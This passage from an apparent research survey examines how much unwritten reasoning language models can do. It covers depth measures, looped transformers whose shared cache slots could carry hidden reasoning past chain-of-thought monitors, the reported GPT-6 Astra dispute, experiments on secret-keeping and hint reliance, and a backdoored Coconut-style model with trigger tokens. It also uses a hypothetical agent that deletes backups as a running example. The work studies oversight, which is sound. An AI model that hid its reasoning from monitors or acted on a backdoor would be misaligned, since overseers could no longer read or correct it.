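The researchers also wrote a program that estimates depth from a model's code, though its estimates are typically about 28% too high. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which uses a similar amount of computation per token. The researchers take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. However, the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and was given a text length of 512 tokens, while Gemma has 48 layers and was given its maximum text length, so much of the gap may come from these differences.

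### Redwood's version and its formula

Later in 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a stricter definition called NLS depth. Under this definition, written tokens count as interpretable only if the model learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, including prose, code and images. Developers also mustn't have added tokens without a human meaning, or used existing tokens to encode some other kind of data.

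The last condition is needed because a developer could train a model to translate its vectors into long passages of English between steps, then back into vectors. Every step would end in text, but the English would only encode the vectors.

Redwood also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A single gate can then do several operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately, or start adding four 16-bit numbers at once. The circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. Under these rules, the smallest Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490, so figures from the two definitions aren't directly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

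For an ordinary transformer, they give an approximate formula:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $S$ is the length of the text. Most of the depth comes from adding up numbers in matrix multiplications. Each layer has three sums over $d$ numbers and one over the feed-forward network's wider vector, which usually has $4d$ numbers, so that sum needs two more levels than a sum over $d$ numbers. Attention adds one sum over the $S$ tokens and one over about 128 numbers, which takes 7 levels. Other operations take about 8 more, so the levels that don't depend on $d$ or $S$ add up to about $2 + 7 + 8 = 17$.

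For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17:

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

The next table shows how changes to this model affect its depth.

| Change | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice the text length | 5,220 |
| Twice the vector size | 5,400 |
| Twice the layers | 10,320 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 5,160,000 |

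Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year if developers keep scaling transformers as they have so far. At that rate, another thousandfold increase would take about 34 years. They found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000.

But a model that uses continuous thoughts isn't necessarily deep. Coconut used six on GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers and 768-number vectors. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a depth of 804 for one forward pass and about 4,800 for six, slightly less than the 60-layer transformer has without any continuous thoughts. The concern is running the same method for hundreds or thousands of steps on a large model.

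Parallelism and randomness, as well as depth, affect what a model can compute. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* proves that latent reasoning can use parallel computation efficiently, while written reasoning allows approximate counting because the program samples tokens at random.

### Why Mamba stays close to a transformer

Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, although the bound for recurrent layers in general suggests a much larger gap. Mamba's update is linear, so a computer can combine its steps in pairs, which takes 17 rounds for a text of 131,072 tokens. Programs usually run Mamba one token at a time, but its depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that can do the computation.

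The property that makes Mamba fast also limits what it can keep track of. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and its predecessor S4 can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, as researchers had already shown for transformers. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of levels, whatever the input's length, if their gates can take any number of inputs and check whether at least $k$ are on.

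Keeping track of shuffled objects is probably outside this class. Suppose a model reads a long series of swaps between five cups and has to work out where a ball ends up. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 3 and then cups 3 and 5 takes it to position 5. In the opposite order, the swaps take it to position 3. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by its own factor, and the order of the factors doesn't change their product. To represent swaps, it would need to move a number from one place in the state to another. The proof that this task is outside TC⁰ relies on a widely held conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all the problems in a slightly larger class.

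The researchers also trained models on the problem, using sequences drawn from 60 ways of rearranging five objects, to find the fewest layers that gave at least 90% accuracy. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, although the two state-space models often needed fewer than the transformer. All three also had difficulty with an easier set of 60 operations that TC⁰ circuits can handle, so the theory doesn't explain all of their difficulty.

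Another researcher reached a similar conclusion by testing the worry that Mamba's recurrence might let it make complex hidden plans. A small model received words such as "two", "double" and "one". After each word, it had to write the running total of letters, wrapping around at 5. It also had to do arithmetic with the words' meanings, again wrapping at 5, without writing the result until the end. For these three words, it would write 3, 4 and 2, while the hidden total, if it started at 0, would be 2, 4 and 0.

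The researcher expected a four-layer Mamba to do better than a four-layer transformer, but it did worse. When the hidden total goes from 2 to 4, the model may need to turn off one number in its state and turn on another, and Mamba's recurrence doesn't let the two interact. The model learned the hidden task when the recurrence was modified to let them interact. It did slightly better without a nonlinear function in the recurrence, so the improvement came from mixing the numbers. The researcher found this reassuring because the modified version would run very inefficiently on current processors, but developers have since found efficient ways to do something similar.

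### Why DeltaNet is deeper

DeltaNet's update mixes the numbers in its state. The setting $\beta$ controls how far a stored value moves towards a new one. If the stored value is 10 and the new value is 0, $\beta = 1$ changes it to 0, while $\beta = 2$ overshoots to −10. $\beta$ is usually between 0 and 1, but *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) showed that allowing values up to 2 makes the layer considerably more powerful.

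A layer that can reverse a sign can keep track of a light switch by reversing the sign at each press. It can also swap two numbers $a$ and $b$. If the new value is zero and the key points equally towards the first number and away from the second, the update gives

$$(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; \Big(a - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(a-b),\;\; b + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(a-b)\Big)$$

With $\beta = 2$, the result is $(b, a)$. With $\beta = 1$, both numbers become their average, which erases their order. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), a single DeltaNet layer with the wider range can track any sequence of swaps between two items, but harder kinds of tracking need more layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof that combining several such updates is enough to learn any regular language, meaning any language that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states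 can recognise.

The wider range requires almost no extra compute, but Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, also called Olmo Hybrid, uses the wider range in three quarters of its layers. It matched a similar transformer on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. The paper also proves that combining attention and DeltaNet layers can solve some problems related to running code that neither can solve alone. So developers have a reason to adopt recurrent layers that can do more unwritten computation, even if they only want cheaper training.

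DeltaNet's steps can still be combined in pairs, but each combination takes more levels. In Mamba, a combination takes about two levels, a multiplication and an addition. Combining 131,072 tokens takes 17 rounds, or $17 \times 2 = 34$ levels. In DeltaNet, a combination means multiplying two matrices. With keys of 128 numbers, that takes one level of multiplications and seven of additions, for a total of $17 \times 8 = 136$ levels. These counts are rough, but a whole transformer layer takes 86 levels in the earlier example. Sheffield and colleagues found that Kimi K3, which uses a descendant of DeltaNet, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. They consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than extra depth from stacking more layers.

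Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, proved that the depth of any linear recurrence is limited. A transformer's depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is about 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A linear recurrence's depth grows by at most about three times that. A nonlinear recurrent network probably needs the square of the logarithm, 256 to 400, even if its state holds very little information. If the state can hold much more, some nonlinear networks can't be computed at any comparably small depth, unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

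The shortcut for small states uses tables. If a state has 10 bits, a circuit can build a table for each token showing which state would follow each of the 1,024 possible states, then combine the tables in pairs. A state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible values, so the tables would be far too large for any permitted circuit. With a state that large, the network's depth may really grow in proportion to the length of the text.

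The same paper tested models on a puzzle equivalent to the file of redirects. The models trained on graphs with up to 100 points, and all learned to solve puzzles of that size. On graphs with 101 to 300 points, the nonlinear network remained nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba and DeltaNet became much less accurate. DeltaNet multiplied long sequences of small matrices about as well as the nonlinear network, and the transformer and Mamba did much worse.

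### Limits of the measure

The score depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count mixtures of tokens as interpretable because they are made of words and the original method doesn't change how the model is trained. This argument is weaker when developers train a model specifically to reason in mixtures, as Butt and colleagues did. Redwood counts mixtures as opaque. If the 60-layer model above reasoned in mixtures for 500 steps, its depth would be around 5,000 counting them as interpretable and 2.6 million counting them as opaque.

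A model can have a high NLS depth without doing much hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive calculations that rescale a table of numbers. Each calculation adds about 100 levels, for a total of about 12,200. But the calculations work on only 16 numbers and have no learned parameters, so they can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition of NLS depth. Models may also fail to use the depth they have. In the word-arithmetic experiment, transformers needed about three extra layers for each additional hidden step.

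Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. Suppose several agents that each reason at length in vectors start sending each other vectors instead of text. Their combined depth may hardly change, but the amount of connected computation that nobody can read increases enormously. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total number of operations in any group of models that exchange information without readable text.

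But a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. Reinforcement learning can turn a model's written reasoning into nonsense or private shorthand without changing the score. Redwood deliberately left readability out of the definition so that a company can calculate the score before training a model. If the definition required clean English, companies might train their models' reasoning to look clean, which could make it less honest.

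Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a separate test for this problem, in which an evaluator paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried information that people couldn't see. Unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop by confusing the model, so they cite an experiment that first trained the model briefly on the paraphrased text.

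## Can a model that writes text still reason at length in its internal loops?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. It still leaves an ordinary text log, from which an engineer with the weights can rebuild its cache. Normally, the fixed number of loops limits how much the model can work out between tokens. But one method of saving memory removes that limit and could let a model continue unwritten reasoning for as long as it keeps writing, even if the words are unrelated to the reasoning. In September 2026, this possibility became part of a public argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

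### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, an open looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. Two of them, the prelude $P$, turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. Four more form a block $R$, which the program runs repeatedly to update a state $s$. The final two, the coda $C$, turn the finished state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. With $r$ loops,

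$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The block receives $e$ again on every loop, so the text continues to influence the calculation. At 32 loops, each token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work with few loops or many. How many it needs depends on the task. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, it came close to its best score after eight loops. On GSM8k's school maths problems, it answered none correctly with one loop and 34.8% correctly with 32, even though it could write out its working both times.

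The loops clearly help, but they may not contain anything like a chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for one by turning Huginn's state into words partway through its loops while it did arithmetic. The paper found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but couldn't rule it out. Huginn also did much better on GSM8k when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on its loops alone.

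### What a fixed number of loops allows

At 32 loops, Huginn is equivalent to an ordinary 132-layer transformer in which many layers share weights. The cache normally has a separate slot for every loop, so on loop 10 the model looks up what it stored for earlier tokens on loop 10, which loops 1 to 9 produced. Information therefore never moves back to an earlier loop, and Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through written text still applies.

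Redwood's formula gives Huginn a depth of about $132 \times 81 \approx 10{,}700$ at 32 loops, for a text of 4,096 tokens. That is twice the depth of the 60-layer transformer in the earlier example. At 64 loops, which Geiping and colleagues also tried, the depth is about 21,000. Sheffield and colleagues point out that looping needn't make a model deeper, since two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120. They are concerned that developers can easily add more loops. With a model like Huginn, developers can do this even after training, by changing one setting.

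For every token, Huginn starts from a state $s_0$ made of random numbers that the log doesn't record, so an exact replay needs the random seed as well as the log and the weights. Without the seed, an engineer could probably still approximate the original vectors. When Geiping and colleagues started the model from several different random states, it followed similar paths each time, a property they call path independence. The vectors from the first few loops would presumably differ most.

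### When loops share cache slots

A cache with a slot for every loop takes up a lot of memory, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, because it grows with the number of loops. Huginn's vectors have 5,280 numbers. If every layer stores a key and a value of that size, at two bytes per number, then 132 layers take

$$2 \times 132 \times 5{,}280 \times 2 \approx 2.8 \text{ million bytes}$$

for each token. That is 20 times as much as Gemma 3-4B, a slightly larger model, needs.

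Geiping and colleagues shrink the cache by letting loops share slots. With $k$ slots, loop $i$ uses slot $i \bmod k$, the remainder after dividing $i$ by $k$. Four slots would cut Huginn's cache to about 0.4 MB per token. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 with the ordinary cache, so sharing seems to do no harm.

But when loops share slots, a later loop's results can reach an earlier loop at the next word. Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots, so that loops 1 and 6 both use slot 1. While the model processes the word "invoice", loop 1 writes to slot 1 and loop 6 later overwrites it. At the next word, loop 1 reads the slot 1 entry for "invoice", which now holds the results of loop 6. The model builds on these for five loops and stores the outcome in slot 1, where loop 1 will read it at the following word.

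Each new token extends the chain by five loops. After 200 tokens it could be 1,000 loops long, although no token goes through more than ten. Geiping and colleagues note that when a token's early loops read the results of later loops from previous tokens, the computation becomes deeper than the number of loops.

The table shows the longest possible unwritten path while Huginn writes 1,000 tokens at 32 loops each.

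| Setup | Longest unwritten path |
|---|---|
| A separate slot for each loop | 132 layers |
| Four shared slots | about 112,000 layers |
| Each token starts from the last token's final state | about 128,000 layers |

With four slots, loop 1 reads the results of loop 29, so each token adds 28 loops of four layers. The last row shows another option that Geiping and colleagues tried, in which each token starts from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. This saves one or two loops per token. That state is a continuous thought passed along with the written text, but it may carry little information from token to token, because Huginn tends to reach much the same state wherever it starts. This path independence offers less protection with shared slots, because the model reads them on every loop, not only at the start.

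A model that used this route well could write almost anything while it reasoned in its loops. The cloud-bill agent could write a long summary of invoices while its loops worked out which backups to delete and in what order. Huginn probably can't do this, because training never rewarded it for using the route. Geiping and colleagues trained it without shared slots and turned sharing on afterwards. A model trained with shared slots might learn to use the route.

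All of this hidden work would still be derived state. The sharing rule is fixed, so the log, the weights, the code and the seed determine every vector. But the engineer has to replay the run in its original order, feeding in the agent's text one token at a time. A fast parallel replay would run loop 1 on every token before it ran loop 2 on any of them. For each token, loop 1 would then read only loop 1 results from slot 1, and the rebuilt cache would be wrong.

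The same fact limits what the agent could do with text it reads. If the server processes a long tool result in a single parallel pass, the computation is only ten loops deep, however long the text is. So the hidden chain grows mainly while the agent writes.

### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Fortune (2026), part of the model used the method to reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper on depth, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim). He was more worried about what might follow than about Astra itself, because a company with a working loop could keep adding passes until the model did nearly all its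 reasoning in vectors.

Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which seems to rule out long chains of continuous thoughts.

The statement is still compatible with a real increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double about every three and a half years. Outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into an actual depth because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

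It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for one token or for a whole run. In an ordinary transformer that writes its reasoning, the two are the same. With shared slots, the depth for a whole run could be thousands of times the depth for one token. If Astra shared slots, Pachocki's statement would be badly misleading, which is some reason to think Astra doesn't.

### Less written reasoning to monitor

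OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. In the main tests, another model read Astra's written reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote more, the gap closed on several tests but remained on others. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol.

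Astra can also complete much longer tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that these tasks may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they take people. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI gave several models instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it was given, Astra described a quiet room with a ceramic mug near the window, then answered the question correctly.

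A trivia question mostly requires memory, so this doesn't show that Astra can reason at length behind unrelated text. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it can't. When a task required written reasoning, Astra seemed unable to hide that reasoning in text about something else. A model that had learned to reason through shared slots might not need to write its reasoning at all, so this result is some evidence against the explanation that Astra has learned to do so.

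### Did the architecture contribute?

According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". Pachocki (2026) gave a similar account in *An Alien Mind* a few days after the release. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to supervise, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also lets them do more without writing anything down.

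Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear. They think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having been a significant factor.

In its system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim than Korbak does. It is confident that architecture doesn't explain the change in how well Astra controls its written reasoning. Controlling written reasoning is a different ability from doing tasks without it, although OpenAI found that the two tend to rise together.

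In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Korbak, Pachocki and others, separately examined how well models reason without writing and how much control they have over their written reasoning. It found that models reason better without writing when pretraining gives them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can instead give a model more control over its written reasoning.

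OpenAI's own research now links some architectural changes to one of the abilities that improved in Astra. That makes Redwood's suggestion more plausible, but it doesn't show that such changes caused the improvement in Astra. Shorter reasoning fits both explanations, because better pretraining and extra depth would each let a model write less.

The public seems to have learned little about the architecture since September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described the original Astra as "reportedly" looped, citing The Information.

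### LatentMathBench

An independent experimenter tried to measure how many steps Astra can do without writing them down. LatentMathBench, published in September 2026, consists of randomly generated chains of arithmetic. One starts with $a = 8$, $b = 9$, $c = 2$ and $d = 3$, then continues:

1. $b = b - d$, which makes $b$ equal to 6.
2. $d = a + 1$, which makes $d$ equal to 9.
3. $b = b - c$, which makes $b$ equal to 4.
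4. $c = d - b$, which makes $c$ equal to 5.

The prompt gives the instructions but not the results, and a chain can be much longer than this. The model has to reply at once with one number, the final value of one variable. The models were told not to reason in writing and were checked to confirm that they had used no reasoning tokens. A model's score is the chain length at which it succeeds half the time.

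Astra managed chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The author concluded that OpenAI's measure of depth is a poor guide to how much a model can do without writing.

The author then noticed that on some long but simple chains, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. The original problems included division with the remainder dropped, which makes guessing easier. For example, if a model divides one random digit from 1 to 9 by another, the answer is 0 or 1 about three quarters of the time, so the model can often guess correctly without knowing either digit.

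To prevent this, the author made two new versions. One only swaps values between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, an operation that compares two numbers' binary digits. These operations can produce any value, so the most obvious shortcuts no longer work. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show how Astra is built. Better pretraining can improve a model's performance on such problems without extra depth. A model can also combine a long series of swaps in pairs, as with the server redirects, instead of doing them in order. The exclusive-or version is harder to shorten this way, and the author considers it the best test of step-by-step calculation.

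Shared cache slots don't obviously explain Astra's lead either. The whole chain is in the prompt, which servers normally process in parallel, so sharing slots as Huginn does would add no depth until the model began to write. Here it writes only one number. To benefit, Astra would have to process the prompt in many small pieces or use some other design.

The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models. The author tried to test Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's system blocked the requests. If a model known to have no loops had scored as well as Astra, that would have weakened the case for looping considerably.

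A better test for shared slots would have the model write a fixed, meaningless passage before it answers. In an ordinary transformer, more filler allows more parallel work but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can carry out. If the number of steps a model could manage in sequence kept rising in proportion to the filler, that increase would be hard to explain without a hidden route from its later loops back to its earlier ones.

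## Can a model carry an aim that an inspector would miss?

An ordinary language model can plan several words ahead without writing the plan down. Researchers have also trained a small model to reason towards harm in continuous thoughts while giving harmless answers. An inspector who reads only the text can therefore miss a plan or harmful reasoning. These experiments covered a short conversation at most, so they don't show whether an unwritten aim could last through hundreds of steps.

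### Where the aim came from

The cloud-bill agent's preference for deleting backups could have one of three origins. It might come from an instruction in the log, such as one on a web page the agent read at step 38. It might be a disposition in the weights, left by training that rewarded low bills. Or the agent might have reached it by reasoning during the run, when it compared invoices at step 40. The origin changes what an engineer has to do for each of the four inspection tasks.

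| Origin | Rebuild the state | Read the aim | Find the source | Remove the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the log | Replay the log | Read the text | Delete the passage and replay | Restart from before the passage, without it |
| Disposition in the weights | Any replay with these weights recreates it | The log may never mention it | Try the model on unrelated tasks | Retrain or replace the model |
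| Conclusion reached during the run | Replay the log, with any missing vectors or seeds | Read the text if the agent wrote it down, otherwise probe the vectors | Find where it first appears and change what came before | Go back and change what led to it |

A disposition in the weights doesn't depend on carried state, so clearing the state doesn't remove it. An inspector can look for such a disposition by giving the model a hundred new tasks that involve backups, each with an empty context, and counting the deletions. This works only if the tasks include whatever triggers it.

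After a reset, the same model could also read the same invoices and reach the same conclusion. To prevent this, the engineer has to change something the conclusion depends on, for example by adding a rule against deleting backups.

Origins can also combine. Suppose the engineer restarts the agent from step 37 and counts how many of 50 runs end with deleted backups, with and without the web page. They then repeat the test with a different model. These made-up results show what they might find:

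| | With the web page | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | 40 | 5 |
| A different model | 6 | 4 |

The page has little effect on the other model, and the agent's model rarely deletes backups without the page. Removing the page would mostly fix this run, but the agent's model would still be unusually easy to influence in this way.

### A plan for the end of the line

Some of the best evidence that an ordinary transformer can hold an unwritten plan comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that roughly correspond to concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active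 features for "rabbit" and "habit".

Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit" instead. Adding a feature for "green" made it write a line that ended in "green". So the features influenced which words the model chose on the way to the rhyme. But this plan lasted only seven words before the model wrote it down.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether models consult their earlier internal states when asked about their intentions. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added a vector for that word to Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had intended it, and sometimes invented a reason.

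The text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on vectors left over from the previous turn. Injected content also survived in the cache in the steering experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. In both cases, though, researchers put the content there. This shows that the model could use a trace of an earlier state one turn later, but not that it could form an intention and keep it.

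### Keeping a number in mind

Other researchers have asked models to choose a secret and then checked whether their later answers fit a single choice. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) describes three such tests on 17 models in total. In one, researchers told the model to think of a number, then asked about a different number in each of several copies of the conversation. If the model had settled on one number, its probability of answering "yes" should have been concentrated there, but it wasn't. In another test, they told the model to think of an object and asked how it compared with other things. After enough questions, models contradicted themselves, for example by claiming that the object was both larger than a car and smaller than a soccer ball.

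The third test is based on a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat the sequence, and then move and discard numbers as instructed. At one point it sets a number aside, and the arithmetic guarantees that the last number left will match it. When models had to answer without written reasoning, the best one named two matching numbers in 26% of 150 trials, and most did so in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning, succeeded every time. Even the low scores may overstate the models' ability, because a model can pass by defaulting to the same number both times.

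*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test. A model chose a secret word and answered four guesses. The researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked about specific words that fitted all its answers. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest.

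Four open models each played 50 games per method. When the program discarded their hidden reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do, they passed 2% to 12% of their games. When it kept all the reasoning, they passed 82% to 98%. A short private note, usually under 100 tokens, worked about as well if the program made the model update it every turn. With this method, the largest model passed all 50 games. A secret that lasts through a conversation can therefore fit into a few lines of text, which an inspector with the complete log could read.

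Keeping the earlier reasoning didn't always make the models consistent. The researchers also asked them to play a patient with a secret illness, and Qwen3-32B was consistent only 16% of the time, even with all its earlier reasoning available.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no agent limited to the visible conversation can reliably play such games. Suppose the visible letters are "_a_e" and the player guesses "g". If the secret word is "game", the agent must say yes, and if it is "cake", it must say no. But the agent chooses its reply $y$ from a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation $H$ and the new guess $x$:

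$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$$

$H$ and $x$ are the same for both words, so the agent can't give the right answer in both cases.

This proof works only if the secret could vary while the conversation stayed the same. A model whose weights always led it to "cake" after a particular opening could play perfectly without writing the word down, and its choice would then be derived state. The models in the experiment could have done this in principle, but their scores suggest they rarely did.

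Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, found the same weakness in a current product. In November 2026 they played five games with ChatGPT Voice, which had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it said how many digits were in the right place and how many were in the number but in the wrong place. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted all its answers.

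ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, and the first contradiction came between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT said that only two digits were right. When asked at the end to reveal its number, it named one in four of the games, and each number contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten. The test was small, using one account on one day, but the researchers published all the transcripts.

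They also simulated a host that has no number and picks each answer at random, with probability proportional to how many of the remaining possible numbers would give that answer. Players averaged 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against a host that had a number. For the same reason, the cloud-bill agent's actions alone may not reveal whether it has a stored plan or decides anew at each step.

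These failures don't rule out long-lived aims in ordinary transformers. A secret number is arbitrary and has to be exact, so one wrong answer ruins the whole game. In the simulations, a host that stayed consistent with its earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. But the agent's instruction and invoices give it a reason to delete backups at every step, so the preference could lapse at step 100 and return at step 101. The experiments suggest only that current models are bad at keeping an arbitrary choice they haven't written down.

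### Does latent reasoning hide the effect of a hint?

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* directly compares monitoring of written and latent reasoning. The researchers gave models a question with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint but a different answer without it. A monitor had to detect this reliance by looking only at the run that included the hint.

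All four models were versions of Llama with one billion parameters. One answered directly and one wrote out its reasoning. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used continuous thoughts that they had learned by imitating written reasoning. SIM-CoT also had a decoder meant to turn each thought back into a written step. Some of the models ignored hints at first, so the researchers trained all four to use them.

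In maths, the written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on the hint, because it would work out one number and then answer with the number from the hint. The last calculation contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases. In everyday questions, the model could usually find plausible reasons for the suggested answer. Its reasoning omitted that answer in only 26% of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 7% of other cases.

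The researchers tested whether these mismatches helped the monitor. In the everyday questions, they replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from a random example. This raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance higher than a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

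Translating continuous thoughts into words with the logit lens also helped in maths. The logit lens treats an internal vector as if it were about to become a token and lists the likely words. A monitor trained on these words did about as well as one trained on written reasoning. SIM-CoT's own decoder didn't help. For everyday questions, it always produced variations on "People ...".

The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's activations while the model answered. The table shows how well this probe worked on sets of questions it wasn't trained on.

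| Model | New maths problems | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. The maths results fit this well. But on the new everyday questions, the probe barely beat guessing for SIM-CoT, and its scores fell much more for both latent models than for the other two. An inspector who tests a probe only on familiar tasks could overestimate how well it will work on new tasks.

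In this experiment, the monitor had to detect whether a visible hint in the prompt had changed the answer, which is easier than finding an aim that the log never mentions.

### A backdoor in six continuous thoughts

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, studied a disposition in the weights. He trained a small GPT-2 model in the style of Coconut on stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral course of action. Two new tokens, T and O, served as triggers. Training examples with T alone contained immoral reasoning but ended in a moral action, while those with both triggers contained immoral reasoning and ended in an immoral action. Continuous thoughts then gradually replaced the written reasoning.

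On 1,000 test stories, the model chose a moral action 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with T alone, and 12.4% with both T and O. O alone had almost no effect, so T must have changed something inside the model that made O effective. Someone who tested the model only with T would see almost nothing wrong.

Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of the six continuous thoughts to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with O alone. He then tested each probe on runs with T alone and runs with no trigger, where the actions looked alike. The probes were right 89.4% of the time on the first thought, 78.3% on the third and 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. He suggests that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses the plan as it settles on a harmless action.

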